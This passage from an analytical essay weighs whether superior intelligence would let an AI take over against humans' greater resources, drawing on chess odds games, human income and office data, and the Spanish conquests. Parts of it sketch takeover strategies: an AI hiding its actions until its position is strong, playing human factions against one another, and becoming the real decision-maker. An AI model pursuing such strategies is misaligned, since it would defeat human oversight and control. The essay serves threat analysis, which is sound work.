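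Despite all this, horizons have grown very fast. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. The trend is more certain than the lengths. When a LessWrong user reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but plausible errors in the human times changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Some doublings are also harder than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier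 for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The growth is also mostly in work that a computer can check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares benchmark trends with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the trends imply horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI observes and 41 times as long as Google does. A factor of 33 is only about five doublings, or 18 months at the reported pace, but Naam finds the gap is widening. An advantage on checkable tasks seems to carry over to messier work, but late and only in part.

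### Barak and Edelman on long, noisy horizons

A working week is still short compared with a campaign to take over the world. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that extra ability helps less the further ahead a plan reaches. They accept for the sake of argument that someone builds an AI that has long-term goals and is far better than all of today's humans in many fields.

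Barak and Edelman's main example is the weather. Over a few days, a sophisticated model forecasts much better than a simple rule. Further ahead its advantage shrinks, and eventually the best possible forecast is the seasonal average. They expect the same of economies and politics, where many people, each hard to predict, react to one another. They borrow the term "Goldilocks zone" from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to skip questions that are too easy or too hard for effort to help. An AI engineer works inside this zone and could far outperform a human engineer, but an AI chief executive mostly works outside it, because the job requires choosing a strategy for the next decade.

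Barak and Edelman also think it is a mistake to compare the AI with unaided humans. Humans would have AI of their own, including systems with only short-term goals, such as writing a program or checking that a network is secure. They imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against a firm run entirely by AI. Both firms have superb engineers, so the all-AI firm has an advantage only in long-term strategy, where they expect ability to matter least.

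The contest model separates two claims in this argument. The first is that the AI's quality advantage is small in the skills that decide the contest. If the AI were only twice as good as humans at long-term strategy, then with 1% of their resources and *m* at 1 it would win about 2% of the time. The second is that long contests are noisy, which corresponds to a low *m*. Noise helps whichever side is weaker. In the table above, lowering *m* from 2 to 0.5 cuts a very strong AI's chance from 99% to 76% but raises a weak one's from 1% to 24%. Unpredictability is therefore a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence would almost certainly win, but not a reason to feel safe from an AI that starts out behind.

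An AI might not need a long plan. A captain who can't forecast next month's storms can still beat a rival by reading tomorrow's weather better every day, and an AI could likewise make one short-term gain after another, revising its plans as events unfolded. A reader of the essay separately objected that an AI has to find only *one* working strategy beyond human understanding, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that there are none. They don't need to show that much, since they claim only that such strategies are unlikely to give a large advantage. Still, showing that most elaborate plans are useless would not show that all of them are.

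In a footnote, Barak and Edelman mention a weakness in the idea of humans aided by AI. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and a chess program could consistently beat programs playing alone. Nobody seems to have held a major tournament of this kind since programs became much stronger, presumably because the human would no longer add anything. Human help could stop being useful in long-term strategy too. The argument also requires the humans' AI tools to keep serving them, which is uncertain if some AI is misaligned.

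When Barak and Edelman wrote, GPT-3 was a leading model and reinforcement learning (training by reward) had achieved little outside games. They expected reinforcement learning to struggle with long tasks because, if every step risks a dead end, the chance of reaching the reward shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. Reinforcement learning has since brought large gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check each answer. But they expected AI to excel at short-term tasks like these, so their claim about strategy over years remains untested.

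### Headroom and the ceiling on intelligence

Even a perfect mind could do little better than humans at a task they already do about as well as anyone could. Grace calls the room for improvement above human performance *headroom* and describes several kinds of task that have little of it. For example, people already play tic-tac-toe perfectly. Forks already provide most of the value they can, so a brilliant designer could make them only slightly better.

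Other tasks lack headroom because they are too hard for anyone. The clearest case is predicting chaotic systems, where a tiny error in measuring the present grows exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measuring today's conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the useful forecast by only about ten doublings, or twenty days. A more intelligent forecaster with the same measurements might gain less than that.

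Tasks leave a lot of room to improve on human performance when thinking time is the bottleneck and working twice as fast is worth twice as much, or when people do them by clumsy methods. Humans can hold only a few digits in their heads, so it was predictable that machines would overtake them at arithmetic. Grace suspects that much human thought is similarly clumsy, and says she uses intuitions about water to reason about macroeconomics.

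A takeover would combine tasks at which an AI could far outperform people with tasks at which it could not. An AI could probably become much better than people at finding flaws in software, but it may only ever be slightly better at predicting how a government will behave in five years.

The AI researcher François Chollet goes further and suggests that intelligence itself has an upper bound. Noah Smith's Asia Times essay on diminishing returns quotes his claim that "Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound." On this view, intelligence measures how efficiently a mind turns experience into skill, and that efficiency has a maximum. Improving it is like making a ball rounder, where further work eventually makes little difference. Chollet grants that the smartest people have not quite reached the bound and that machines have better memory and speed, but he thinks people can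 get most of those benefits from tools.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Smith also quotes, think that in many areas the remaining error comes from chance rather than human limitations. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. This prediction is more specific than the claim that intelligence has a general limit, so it is easier to test.

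Even if Chollet is right about efficiency, much of the scaling premise could still hold. Speed, memory and the ability to run thousands of copies do not count as intelligence on his definition, but they would all raise the AI's quality advantage or its resources in the contest model. Smith makes a similar reply about economic growth. He adds that AI may be able to use patterns too complex for any person to understand or explain. If so, giving people better tools would not close the gap.

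A more general reply is that only relative ability counts in a contest. A sprinter close to the limit of human speed still loses to one slightly closer. Grace lists competitive tasks among those with a lot of headroom because each extra bit of skill is worth having as long as the opponent keeps competing. But contests can run out of headroom too. A competent tic-tac-toe player can always force a draw, even against a superintelligence. Grace also imagines superb AI prosecutors facing equally good AI defence lawyers, which would leave the outcomes of trials much as they were.

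The other reply is that humans are unlikely to be near the ceiling. Human brains evolved under constraints such as scarce food and the size of the birth canal, and nothing about evolution guaranteed the best possible design. People also vary widely in ability. Grace puts the gap between the best and worst human chess players at about 2,000 Elo points, which means the weaker player would expect to score about one point in 100,000 games. Programs on ordinary laptops now play far better than the best humans. Grace guesses that there is also a lot of room for improvement in the tasks that matter, though she calls it an open question. Chess players learned how far they were from the ceiling only when programs surpassed them, and nobody has yet seen a comparable demonstration in governing a country or fighting a war.

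## Intelligence against resources in chess

Chess players can measure how much extra material makes up for a given difference in skill, whereas the contest model above relied on an assumed trade-off between skill and resources. In a game at *piece odds*, the stronger player starts without a knight, a rook or a queen. If the two players score equally over many such games, the missing piece offsets the gap between their Elo ratings.

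### titotal's games against Stockfish

The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, tried to find how large a handicap an ordinary player needs to beat the program Stockfish. titotal's rating is about 1100, by a rough online conversion, and Stockfish 14's is about 3549. Based on those ratings, titotal would be expected to win roughly one in 1.3 million games with equal pieces.

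When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. When it started without its two bishops, titotal won two of four games. When it started without a rook, titotal lost about twenty games before drawing one, and played about thirty more before winning. When it started without a knight, Stockfish won every game.

titotal's method was to avoid large mistakes and trade pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth nine points, a rook five, and a bishop or knight three, the side with the extra queen starts with 39 points against 30, or 30% more. Once both sides have traded off their bishops and knights, the count is 27 against 18, or 50% more, and Stockfish has fewer pieces left with which to set traps.

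Two bishops are worth only one point more than a rook, so the difference in points does not explain why the rook helped so much less. titotal attributes this to the rook starting in the corner and usually doing little until late in the game. Stockfish was in effect playing with equal forces in the opening, and it had usually won back most of the difference by the time the extra rook came into play. Resources therefore help little if their owner can't use them in time.

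Extra pieces are also worth less to a player who uses them badly. titotal quotes grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who values a knight at around 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is close to international master level (rated about 2400). His estimate falls to about 600 points when he plays students rated 1800, and to perhaps 50 points between average eight-year-olds, who soon lose a piece by mistake anyway.

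titotal was answering Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and thought there was little point in discussing the details because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". titotal replied that an amateur can beat even Stockfish, given an extra queen. If humans caught a misaligned AI early, they would have a huge advantage in resources, and titotal thinks that at some level of imbalance the task becomes too hard for any intelligence. A less intelligent AI that humans could control might also defeat a much more intelligent one that they couldn't. titotal does not claim to know what the equivalent of a queen would be.

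### Why Stockfish is bad at giving odds

Many readers objected that Stockfish was the wrong opponent for this test. It looks for the move that does best against perfect replies. That works very well in an even game, but a side without its queen loses to perfect replies whatever it does, so Stockfish chooses the slowest loss. One reader had noticed that in lost endgames its king runs away to delay checkmate by a few moves, which leaves its other pieces undefended and makes the opponent's win easier. Its developers had also tuned it on ordinary games, not on games that begin with a queen missing.

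Strong humans handle such positions differently. Readers pointed out that the grandmasters Aman Hambleton and Hikaru Nakamura each played a long series of online games in which they deliberately gave up the queen early, and still reached Chess.com ratings of about 2100 and 2500, respectively. Neither would have a realistic chance against Stockfish in an even match. The comparison is loose, because the games were fast and Hambleton got a pawn for his queen, but it suggests that playing well with fewer pieces is partly a separate skill from playing well with equal pieces.

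*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains the difference with rock-paper-scissors. Someone who chooses at random can't lose on average to anyone, but also gains nothing against an opponent who always plays rock. Switching to paper beats that opponent but makes the player predictable. Stockfish plays the chess equivalent of the random strategy, while an engine that gives odds well has to risk the equivalent of playing paper.

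### The Leela odds bots

Volunteers have since built such an engine from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned chess by playing against itself. Their first versions only changed the contempt setting, which makes the program choose moves as if its opponent were weaker. An early post, *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, put the strength of the queen-odds version at about 1800 on the website Lichess in rapid games, which usually give each player about 15 minutes. titotal's rapid rating there was 1600.

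Then the volunteers began to train networks for particular handicaps. Kaufman describes the method in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, as does a fellow volunteer. A copy of Leela with a piece missing plays 100,000 to 500,000 games, always with the same colour, against networks trained to imitate people. The new network therefore learns strong play for one side and human play for the other, so its search can look for moves that people tend to answer badly.

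The first results came in November 2024. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reported a match that Leela played at knight odds against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes each plus ten seconds a move. Leela won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2. The best earlier record against grandmasters under such conditions was the engine Komodo's, with 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses.

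A stricter test took place in Jerusalem in November 2025. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, the human players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, and prize money gave them a reason to try hard. Leela moved at blitz speed on a home computer running up to twelve games at once. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 of 31 games at rook odds against players with an average rating of 2166. Most of the players were aged 12 to 23, and young players are often stronger than their ratings, so the figures may understate Leela's performance.

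In all five human wins, the player's accuracy was at least 97% on Lichess's measure, which compares a player's moves with Stockfish's. Some players lost with accuracies of 90% to 92%. Five wins are too few to make 97% a firm threshold, but the games show that an extra rook left little room for error. Typically, Leela gradually reduced its disadvantage until one serious human mistake made the game close, then won after a series of smaller mistakes.

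Leela does much better when its opponents have only a few minutes. Between February and December 2025 it played 59 blitz games at rook odds against grandmasters in the world's top 50, winning 39, drawing 11 and losing 9. It did even better at knight odds. Kaufman wrote in April 2025, replying to M ANSARI in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, that top-50 grandmasters had played about 180 such games, winning none and drawing about 15%.

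Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess, played three matches in 2025 against the chess engine Leela, which started each game without one of its pieces. At knight odds, he won the first game, drew two and lost 13 (Kaufman, 2025, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*). He then lost 9.5–4.5 at rook odds. Kaufman says Nakamura had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference (2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*). He drew the third match, which was played at queen odds and in even faster games. Jaan Ehlvest, a grandmaster once ranked fifth in the world, lost 3–1 at queen odds in three-minute games, according to a post by Kaufman quoted in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (Restrepo, 2025).

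Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a public contest in March 2026 in which Leela gave up its queen and its opponent gave up a knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to score more than half the points in 30 consecutive blitz games. Leela took over 86% of the points in the first 300 games, so he gave the humans an extra second per move. Players with master titles then played more than 400 additional games, and only Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is over 2700, won the prize. He finished 20–14 ahead after losing on his first day. Kaufman then set a challenge in which Leela starts without either knight, and predicted that it would again take a player of about Xiong's strength to win.

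From all these results one can estimate the rating at which a human would break even:

| Missing piece | Against Stockfish | Against Leela, blitz | Against Leela, classical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | no estimate | above any human | about 2600 |
| Rook | about 1750 | about 2900 | about 2400 |
| Queen | about 700 | about 2400 | no estimate |

The Stockfish column is rough because it applies the Elo formula to titotal's few games, and the Leela columns rely mostly on Kaufman's estimates. Even so, the difference is very large. At queen odds, the break-even point is about 1,700 points higher against Leela than against Stockfish. Some of that difference comes from the time control. If longer games lower the break-even point against Leela by about 600 points at queen odds, as they seem to at rook odds, a difference of about 1,100 points remains.

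### What moved the exchange rate

Much of the change came from giving the engine a model of its opponent's errors. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, measured how much such a model is worth at queen odds. In an ordinary search, the program works out good replies for its opponent as well as good moves for itself. The longer it searches, the better the replies it finds, until it rejects every trap because a perfect opponent would see through it. Joshi's method freezes the opponent's expected replies after a brief search, mistakes included, and goes on searching for the best way to take advantage of them. The two methods won the following shares of games against the same opponent:

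| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Joshi's method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

More computation first helped and then hurt the program when it used ordinary search, but kept helping when it used a realistic model of its opponent. The scaling premise is therefore not obvious, since extra computation made the program worse when it started from a false assumption about its opponent. This offers little reassurance about a takeover, though, because the AI in premise 1 would know without being told that people make mistakes.

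The odds bots also keep the position complicated. Kaufman notes that it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4, so Leela avoids even trades, the reverse of titotal's strategy. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* shows it retreating a knight to a worse square just to avoid an exchange. Leela also chooses odd pawn formations that few people have played against.

Time pressure adds to both effects. Leela moves quickly whatever the time limit, so a longer game gives extra thinking time only to the human. The chess programmer Whittington objects in *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026) that very fast games prove nothing because people make silly oversights in them. Kaufman answers that a strong grandmaster in a blitz game plays about as well as a player rated 2200 with half an hour, so a fast game still measures something. He agrees that Leela would perform several hundred rating points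 worse at long time limits. In a slow match at knight odds in January 2025, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin beat Leela by two wins to one, with five draws. The volunteers had not yet adopted Joshi's method. Kaufman called beating grandmasters under those conditions a realistic goal for the near future in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*.

None of these techniques would work against an opponent who made no mistakes. As another participant in Whittington's discussion pointed out, good play wins with a queen against a knight, so the bot can't even draw unless the human makes a mistake. The exchange rate therefore depends as much on how often people make mistakes as on how well the machine plays.

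### Larger handicaps, and Go

Leela can't overcome every handicap. In *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, Gillen graphed results for a version that offers fourteen larger handicaps, from two missing knights to a missing queen and both rooks. Gillen thinks the data overstate Leela's strength, because people who start winning tend to stop or move on to a harder setting, people who keep losing often carry on, and players are tempted to hurry when Leela moves fast. One reader, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess, beat Leela after about nine attempts when it played without its bishops and knights. The reader credited advice from chess books, such as trading pieces when ahead.

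Gillen expects Leela could still improve moderately. It learned from an average of many human players, but could in principle study one person's past games to predict that person's mistakes.

In Go, the weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, which allows much finer handicaps than removing chess pieces. The main developer of KataGo, a leading Go program, estimates that it could give the very best professionals about two stones in games at tournament speed, provided they did not use tricks that target its weaknesses. Against weaker professionals, or in very fast games, it might be able to give three or four. KataGo has had only a little training for handicap games, by playing games where one side could search up to eight times as much as the other. Its developer thinks it plays too "honestly", and that strong human players would do better than KataGo at giving more than six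 stones to much weaker opponents. If training on human games helped in Go as much as it did in chess, two stones would be an underestimate.

### What does not carry over to a contest for control

One reader of titotal's post thought the exercise pointless, because the handicap at which an amateur can beat Stockfish is basically no guide to what humans would need to beat a superhuman AI. The reader is right about the numbers, since nobody can convert a queen into data centres or army divisions. Even within chess, the handicap needed depended on the engine. An extra queen was plenty for titotal against Stockfish, but it was not enough for a former world number five against Leela in blitz.

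Chess can still test general claims. Another reader replied that if Stockfish had kept winning against overwhelming material, that would have been some evidence that intelligence beats everything. Stockfish did not keep winning in titotal's games, which are therefore a counterexample to the claim that a far more intelligent side wins whatever the resources. Leela's games show that a competent player with a large advantage in resources can still lose.

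An AI would have several advantages in the real world that Leela lacks in chess. It could hide what it was doing and wait until its position was strong, which Leela can't do because both players see the whole board and know that a game is in progress. It might develop new technology, whereas the rules of chess fix what each piece can do. It could also bargain with some humans against others, while chess pieces never change sides. And if it thought much faster than people, it could act many times before they responded, whereas Leela has to wait for its opponent to move.

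Other differences between chess and a real takeover attempt would help humans. Leela's opponents can't switch off its computer, but an AI might depend for a long time on electricity and hardware that people control. The handicap could also be far greater than a queen. Even without its queen and both rooks, the largest handicap in Gillen's data, Leela keeps about half its material (20 of 39 points), whereas an AI running in one company's data centre would have a tiny fraction of the resources of the world's governments. Leela's skill at giving odds comes from hundreds of thousands of training games in which losing did it no harm, and an AI could hardly rehearse a takeover that often against real governments. The human players also had no computer help. With Stockfish choosing their moves, the players in Jerusalem would have had little trouble winning with an extra rook, so the outcome of a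 takeover attempt would depend heavily on whether humans had AI they could trust.

An AI could probably win a contest for control without being better than humans at everything. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a blocked position in which one side has extra pieces but can't break through. A beginner can see that the game is a draw, yet Stockfish evaluates it as winning for that side. Stockfish hardly ever loses a game because of this blind spot, and its rating is more than 800 points above the highest any human has reached. The exceptions that premise 1 allows might matter just as little in a contest for control.

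But blocked positions also show how a weaker side can hold out. Pablo Restrepo, an amateur, played Leela 14 times at rook odds and drew five of the games. In the ones he posted below Kaufman's report on Nakamura, he built a wall of pawns and moved his king back and forth while Leela searched for a way through. A draw is only half a point in chess, but in a contest for control it would leave humans in charge. If draws count as successes, the players in Jerusalem held off Leela in 13 of their 31 games, and Nakamura did so in half of his games at rook odds. But holding off an AI about half the time would not be enough if it could keep trying.

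## Intelligence and power among people and societies

In chess, players can measure how much skill makes up for a missing piece. Outside games, the effects of intelligence are harder to separate from those of resources, because intelligent people and species also acquire tools, allies and institutions. Introductions to AI risk often begin with human dominance over other animals and treat it as evidence of what intelligence can do. Other evidence includes data on who gains money and political office within human societies, and the history of small forces that conquered empires.

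### Why humans dominate other species

The comparison with other animals supports the scaling premise only if intelligence explains why humans became dominant. Grace doubts that it does. Elephants are far more intelligent than gnats, but they don't rule gnats or have obviously more control over their surroundings. Humans are the only species whose intelligence has come with enormous power, and a single case is compatible with several explanations.

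Grace attributes this to people sharing their discoveries and building on them. She imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, an average person in 21st-century America who can order drinks from across the oceans. Much of Bob's power comes from the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them, rather than his own. Bob's society also coordinates much better. He has banks and the internet, while Alice could hope for an occasional meeting of tribes at most. Grace adds that within a single society, geniuses live much as average people do.

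The anthropologist Joseph Henrich sets out the research behind this view in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He describes European explorers who starved in places where local people had lived for generations. The explorers were intelligent but didn't know which local plants to eat or how to make them safe. Henrich also discusses tests in which two-year-old children did about as well as chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantity and cause, but far better at learning from a demonstration. He concludes that humans stand out mainly because they learn so well from one another, which lets them accumulate more knowledge than any one person could work out. The tests are only suggestive, because children keep developing and adults outperform chimpanzees on nearly all such problems.

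But learning from others is itself a cognitive ability, and nobody could teach a chimpanzee calculus. So culture doesn't replace intelligence as the explanation for human dominance, but it does change how power is likely to depend on intelligence. Once a species is intelligent enough to use language and copy skills accurately, its power can keep growing for thousands of years while its brains stay much the same. That looks like the threshold relation described earlier, and humans have already crossed the threshold. Unless there is a higher one, an AI that surpassed people in intelligence might not gain the kind of advantage over them that people have over chimpanzees.

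### Whether AI would inherit the same advantages

If shared knowledge and coordination made humans powerful, AI may be able to use both better than humans do, which is Grace's own best guess. A copy of a trained AI system starts with everything the original learned, whereas a student can spend years learning part of what a teacher knows. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, lists other advantages a future system might have, including reading thousands of books in seconds, reasoning far faster than a brain and running copies of itself on thousands of machines. With advantages like these, AI could outdo people without being more intelligent. The cultural explanation therefore weakens the comparison with animals as evidence for the scaling premise, but it gives much less reason to think a takeover would fail.

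Some human knowledge is not written down. People pick up habits by living among others, and a factory owner benefits from the designers' work without being able to explain it. Grace expects that AI systems could learn such things if they had the same opportunities as people, but people may not give them those opportunities.

She also thinks many people compare the AI with the wrong thing. About a hundred thousand people worked for several years on the Manhattan Project to build the first atomic bombs, even with the help of John von Neumann, a mathematician famous for his intelligence. Someone who expects a mind somewhat better than one person's to invent better weapons than such a project is, in Grace's words, "off by a factor of about a hundred thousand". A person twice as intelligent as anyone else would get a larger share of the technology that everyone can buy, not technology twice as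 good.

Some tasks are exceptions because adding more people of the same ability doesn't help. If no mathematician can solve problems above difficulty 9, the first AI to solve a 10 surpasses the best mathematician and the whole of society at once. Taking control of the world would probably involve some tasks like this and others that need a lot of ordinary work, so the total amount of AI thinking matters as well as its quality. Grace suggests that AI systems slightly more capable in total than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but that systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could.

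Who benefits from the work also matters. Grace expects AI systems to sell most of their intellectual labour, as people do, rather than build up a private stock of inventions. Their discoveries would then be available to everyone, and the systems' owners would collect the pay. A system could still gain some influence, for example by writing advertisements that slightly served its own goals. If its advantage came mostly from cooperating with other copies, people could limit that advantage by restricting which copies communicate and how much computing power they get. But companies would have commercial reasons to let their AI systems work together, and such restrictions would do less to contain a single system of overwhelming intelligence.

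### Intelligence and income

Data on individuals can test the scaling premise more directly, because people in the same society inherit much the same knowledge. Grace cites estimates that someone with an IQ of 130 earns roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone with an average IQ of 100. Similarly, *National IQ and National Productivity*, by the economist Garett Jones (2011), reports that 15 extra IQ points, or one standard deviation, are associated with about 15% higher wages within a country. In one study of rural Pakistan, the figure was 13%. Thirty extra points would then add about a third to a person's wages, a useful advantage but small compared with the differences in wealth between people.

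Intelligence could have a stronger effect among the very successful, which average wages would not show. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) examined this in 59,000 Swedish men who had taken a compulsory cognitive test for military service. Men with higher wages had higher scores on average, but only up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, the average score stayed at about one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them.

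*On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) used similar military tests in Finland and found that, unlike in Sweden, average ability rose faster and faster towards the top of the earnings scale. Its measure of earnings included business income, while the Swedish one covered only wages, but Terviö called the reason for the different results a mystery. A later paper by Terviö and two colleagues, reported in *IQ matters more at the very top* (Cowen, 2024), found the same steepening in Norway. In its data on over 350,000 men from each country, the top 1% of earners scored about one standard deviation higher than median earners.

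The studies differ on how scores change with income among top earners, but their estimates of how high top earners score on average are similar. The average top earner scores higher than about five men in six, so many equally able men earn far less.

### Intelligence and high office

Sweden's military tests also let us check Patel's suspicion that skill at abstract thinking has little to do with power. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) matched the test results of men born between 1951 and 1980 with records of everyone who ran for municipal or national office. Most of the men took the tests at 18, long before any of them held office, so holding office could not have improved their scores.

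Mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man and members of parliament 0.84, equivalent to about 10 and 13 IQ points. Average scores rose with each step from unsuccessful candidates to council members, mayors and members of parliament. Family background explains only part of this, because elected politicians also outscored their own brothers, by a margin 70% as large as their margin over the population. Mayors also scored about 0.7 standard deviations above average in interviews with psychologists that assessed leadership potential.

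These differences imply a definite but limited advantage. Suppose that the scores of members of parliament vary as much as everyone else's but have a mean 0.84 standard deviations higher. Each extra standard deviation then multiplies a man's odds of being a member by about 2.3, so a man with an IQ of 130 is about five times as likely to be one as a man with an IQ of 100. But parliament has only 349 seats, so very few men with an IQ of 130 are members. Doctors and academic social scientists scored higher than mayors on the cognitive test, but the academics had some of the lowest leadership scores of the professions that Dal Bó and his co-authors compared.

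The workable version of the scaling premise predicts a constant multiplier. If it held for a mind ten standard deviations above the human average, that mind's odds would be more than 4,000 times an average man's. But the data can't show that it would hold. The constant multiplier follows from the assumption about how the scores are spread, and the military test gives everyone in the top 4% the same score, so it can't distinguish a clever man from an exceptional one or show what happens beyond the human range.

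Running a large company is another form of power. *Are CEOs born leaders?*, by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, used data on 1.3 million Swedish men, 26,000 of whom were chief executives at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median chief executive of a large company (at least $1.3 billion in assets) was in the top 17% for cognitive ability. He was in the top 5% on a measure that combined cognitive ability, personality and height, weighted by how well each predicted who became a chief executive.

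Personality predicted this best, followed by cognitive ability and then height. So Patel's guess that height matters more than abstract thinking appears to be wrong for chief executives. It might still be right for presidents and dictators, who are too few and too different from one another for a study like this.

Adams and colleagues also found that for every chief executive of a large company, more than 100 other managers had a better combination of traits than the median chief executive but didn't get such a job during the seven years of the study. The traits explained only about a tenth of the extra pay that these chief executives received. Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits may be necessary for reaching the top but are not sufficient.

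Some of this shortfall is unavoidable. When thousands of qualified people compete for a few hundred jobs, most will fail however much ability matters. Military tests also leave out much of what this report means by intelligence, such as persuasion and political judgement, and measuring those skills better might predict success more accurately. On the other hand, voters and company boards value ability when they choose politicians and chief executives. Swedish voters rank politicians' competence among their top three reasons for choosing a party. An AI that tried to take power against people's wishes could not count on being chosen.

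### How much people differ from one another

Someone who expects a takeover could reply that all these comparisons are between nearly identical minds. If the smartest and least smart people are close together on the scale of possible intelligence, we can learn little from the differences between them about a mind far above them all.

Grace tests this by comparing the 2,000 Elo points between the best and worst human chess players with the range below them. According to guesses she found on a chess forum, an amateur is between 400 and 2,800 points better than someone who moves at random, so the range of human skill may be as large as the range below it. Computers also took decades to cross the human range. They reached amateur level in the 1950s and beat the world champion in 1997.

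If other abilities resemble chess, people differ enough for us to learn about intelligence and power by comparing them, since Stockfish's lead over the best humans is less than half the range among people. But chess ratings measure practice as well as ability, and the worst players have hardly practised, so people may differ much less in general intelligence. Forum guesses that span 2,400 points are also weak evidence about the range below human level.

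A better objection to the human data is that people are alike in ways that an AI would not share. Every man in the Swedish studies had one body, thought at roughly human speed, and could not copy himself. The data show that intelligence is a modest advantage among people who are nearly equal in these respects, but not how much power someone would gain if he could do a year's thinking in a day.

### Individuals and nations

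In *Hive Mind*, Jones argues that data on individuals understate the importance of intelligence because most of its benefits go to other people. Within a country, 15 more IQ points are associated with 15% higher wages, but across countries, he reports, the same difference is associated with about 150% higher productivity. He calls this the paradox of IQ and compares a nation to a beehive, in which an unskilled bee in a productive hive does better than a skilled bee in an unproductive one.

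He suggests several reasons why groups gain more from intelligence than individuals do. People with higher scores save more, which gives everyone more machinery to work with. They also cooperate more in experiments where players meet repeatedly, and they are more likely to support the market-oriented policies he considers good for growth. Some products, such as computer chips, are worthless if anyone on the team makes a serious mistake, so small differences in skill can lead to large differences in output.

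Two experiments that Jones describes suggest that intelligence helps people create value together but does not help them take it from an opponent. In the first, business students bargained over the price of tin, and those with higher scores on a business school admissions test did not get better prices. In the second, students negotiated a complicated contract for a shop in a mall, and pairs with higher average scores found more ways to increase the total value of the deal. Business students are a narrow group, so this is weak evidence about a superintelligence, but it does suggest that an AI might gain more power by offering people good deals than by outwitting them.

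The national figures are much less reliable than the data on individuals. Most come from a database by the psychologist Richard Lynn, which other scholars have severely criticised. It mixes carefully chosen samples with results from whatever classrooms researchers had tested. Wealth also raises test scores, and Jones himself cites studies that link lead, arsenic and poor nutrition to lower IQ. The economists Eric Hanushek and Dennis Kimko, who found a similar contrast using school tests, thought that simple comparisons between countries overstated the effect of test scores on growth.

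Evidence from migrants separates some of these effects. Jones and Schneider (2010), in *IQ in the Production Function*, found that each point of a home country's average IQ predicted about 1% higher wages for its emigrants in the United States. They calculated that the effect of IQ on people's own productivity explains only about a sixth of global income inequality. The rest must come from other differences between countries, which intelligence may or may not cause.

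If Jones is even partly right, a society of AI systems could be much more powerful than one system's performance would suggest. Each would benefit from the others' skill and reliability, and they would keep those benefits if they worked mainly with one another. But if they worked throughout the human economy, many of the benefits would go to people.

### The conquests of Mexico and Peru

Averages might also miss the rare cases in which a small group gains control of a much larger one. Grace separates two assumptions about such contests. One is that whoever has more control now will tend to gain more, which would favour humans. The other is that the more intelligent side will gain control even if it starts with less. The Spanish conquests are the best-known examples of a side winning after starting with very little.

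Hernán Cortés set out for Mexico in 1519 with 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, part of a history textbook. Two years later he captured Tenochtitlán, the Aztec capital. Francisco Pizarro had even fewer men in Peru. The Inca ruler Atahualpa had an army of some 40,000 nearby and felt he had little to fear from the Spaniards. They ambushed him, collected an enormous ransom in gold and then executed him, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*. They took the capital, Cuzco, in 1533.

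These cases count against the idea that an AI would need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over. The Spaniards controlled a tiny fraction of the resources of the empires they attacked and knew little about those empires. They were also divided, since Cortés was disobeying his superiors and had to defeat a force they sent to arrest him. They had better weapons, but a soldier in steel armour could still be killed. They also had useful experience, and Pizarro, for example, could copy Cortés's method of seizing the ruler. An AI with a moderate advantage in technology and strategy might do something similar, perhaps by advising one human faction against another and gradually becoming the real decision-maker.

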